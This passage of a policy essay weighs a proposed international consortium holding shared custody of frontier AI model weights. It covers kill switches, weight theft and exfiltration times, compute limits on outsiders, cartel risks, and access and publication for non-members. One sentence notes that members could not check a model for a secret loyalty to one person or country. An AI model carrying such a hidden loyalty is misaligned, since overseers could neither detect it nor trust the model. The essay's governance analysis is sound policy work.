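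A split key protects a stored file, but custodians have to unlock the weights before anyone can run the model. Soldiers from the host country could then take over the data centre and keep the machines running. Under Forethought's plan, half the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch. The switch would help only if it worked before the soldiers disconnected it. It could also give each founder a way to blackmail the rest. If each of nine governments could use it alone and had a 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly, there would be a 37 per cent chance that at least one did.

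Thieves could also copy the weights once they were unlocked. A model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would take about 37 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If operators limited all traffic leaving the building to one megabyte a second, copying would take about 32 days, which would give guards much more time to notice. The companies that trained the model would have the weights before anyone encrypted them, so they would need equally strict security. After a theft, the thief could use the model even if the custodians refused every request.

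Unlocking a model for one purpose also does not prevent its use for others. If members approved a model for drug research, they would still need some way to check that the host was not using it to design weapons.

### Keeping outsiders from catching up

Custody would do little to prevent misuse if outsiders could build or download equally capable models. Open-weight models lag the most capable models by so little that members would have to restrain open-weight developers almost immediately. Bostrom's case for global governance applies here too, because one country that allowed unrestricted training could undo the arrangement.

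Most people would hardly notice the policing at first, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues note that cloud providers already track the size of their customers' runs, and they propose monitoring chips more closely as well, perhaps with a register of who owns the most advanced ones.

But the limit on outsiders would have to fall as training became more efficient, the same problem Toner raised about nonproliferation. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a limit starting at Forethought's 10²⁷ operations would have to drop to MAGIC's 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Inspectors would then have to watch many more companies and universities, and eventually perhaps private computers. The consortium's own discoveries could speed this up. Hausenloy and his co-authors warn that if MAGIC found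 ways to get the same ability from smaller models and the methods spread, others could use them to make the largest models much more capable.

Shared custody might therefore give governments some extra years to build defences with a tolerable loss of privacy, but maintaining it for decades could require the kind of surveillance that custody was meant to avoid.

### The members as a cartel

Governments that share the keys to a model will find it hard to use it against each other, but they could agree to let each other use it at home. A government that wanted to track its opponents might vote for a neighbour's surveillance programme in return for support for its own. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, since each member would fear the others and demand checks. It also expects few democratic leaders to want to be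 dictators. These are fair reasons to prefer a coalition, but the checks its members demand to protect themselves from each other might not protect their citizens.

The draft treaty would let members set limits on the model's goals, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one person or country. This could protect citizens too, but members would have no reliable way to check the model for a secret loyalty.

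Members would control the most advanced models, so they could also act as a cartel, agreeing not to compete and setting the price and conditions for everyone else. In Forethought's plan, countries that trained large models without permission or attacked members would lose all AI-related trade, and the members would decide who had broken the rules.

Countries outside the consortium might have little leverage against its members. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that outsiders could restrain a single leading country by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. These threats would be less credible against a consortium, which would have more military power and could include the entire chip supply chain. If more countries joined, the ban on outside training would be easier to enforce, but fewer independent countries would remain to resist the members or offer their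 citizens an alternative. Caplan makes a similar objection to world government.

### Access for everyone else

Non-members might accept the arrangement if they could count on using the models. Forethought proposes offering cheap, restricted access to countries that keep the rules, along with a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. It would also reserve 10 per cent of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If 193 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of the world's people would get about 0.08 per cent. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, that country's share would be a little over $9 per person, so access to the models would probably be worth more than the money.

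Nuclear fuel is a precedent for guaranteed supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their usual supplier for political reasons. The reserve gives countries less need to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. But a country keeps the fuel after delivery, whereas members of an AI consortium could cut off a non-member's access at any time.

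The treaty could require a supermajority vote or an independent court's approval before members cut off anyone's access. That would protect countries better than individuals, because a government with guaranteed access could still deny it to a dissident.

If the consortium published its older models, people would have copies that neither its members nor the people's own governments could take back. It might release each model's weights after two years, with the virology module removed if researchers could make the removal hard to reverse. Under Forethought's plan, though, publication would be a major decision, which the United States or any four founders could block. It would be better for the public if publication were automatic unless two-thirds of the members voted against it.

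However, a model's age is a poor measure of its safety. A two-year-old model might still guide a novice through making a virus, and outside developers could use it to catch up with the consortium. Somebody would have to decide whether defences were ready for each release. Consortium members would have the most information, but they would also profit from delay, so an independent panel should decide and publish its reasons.
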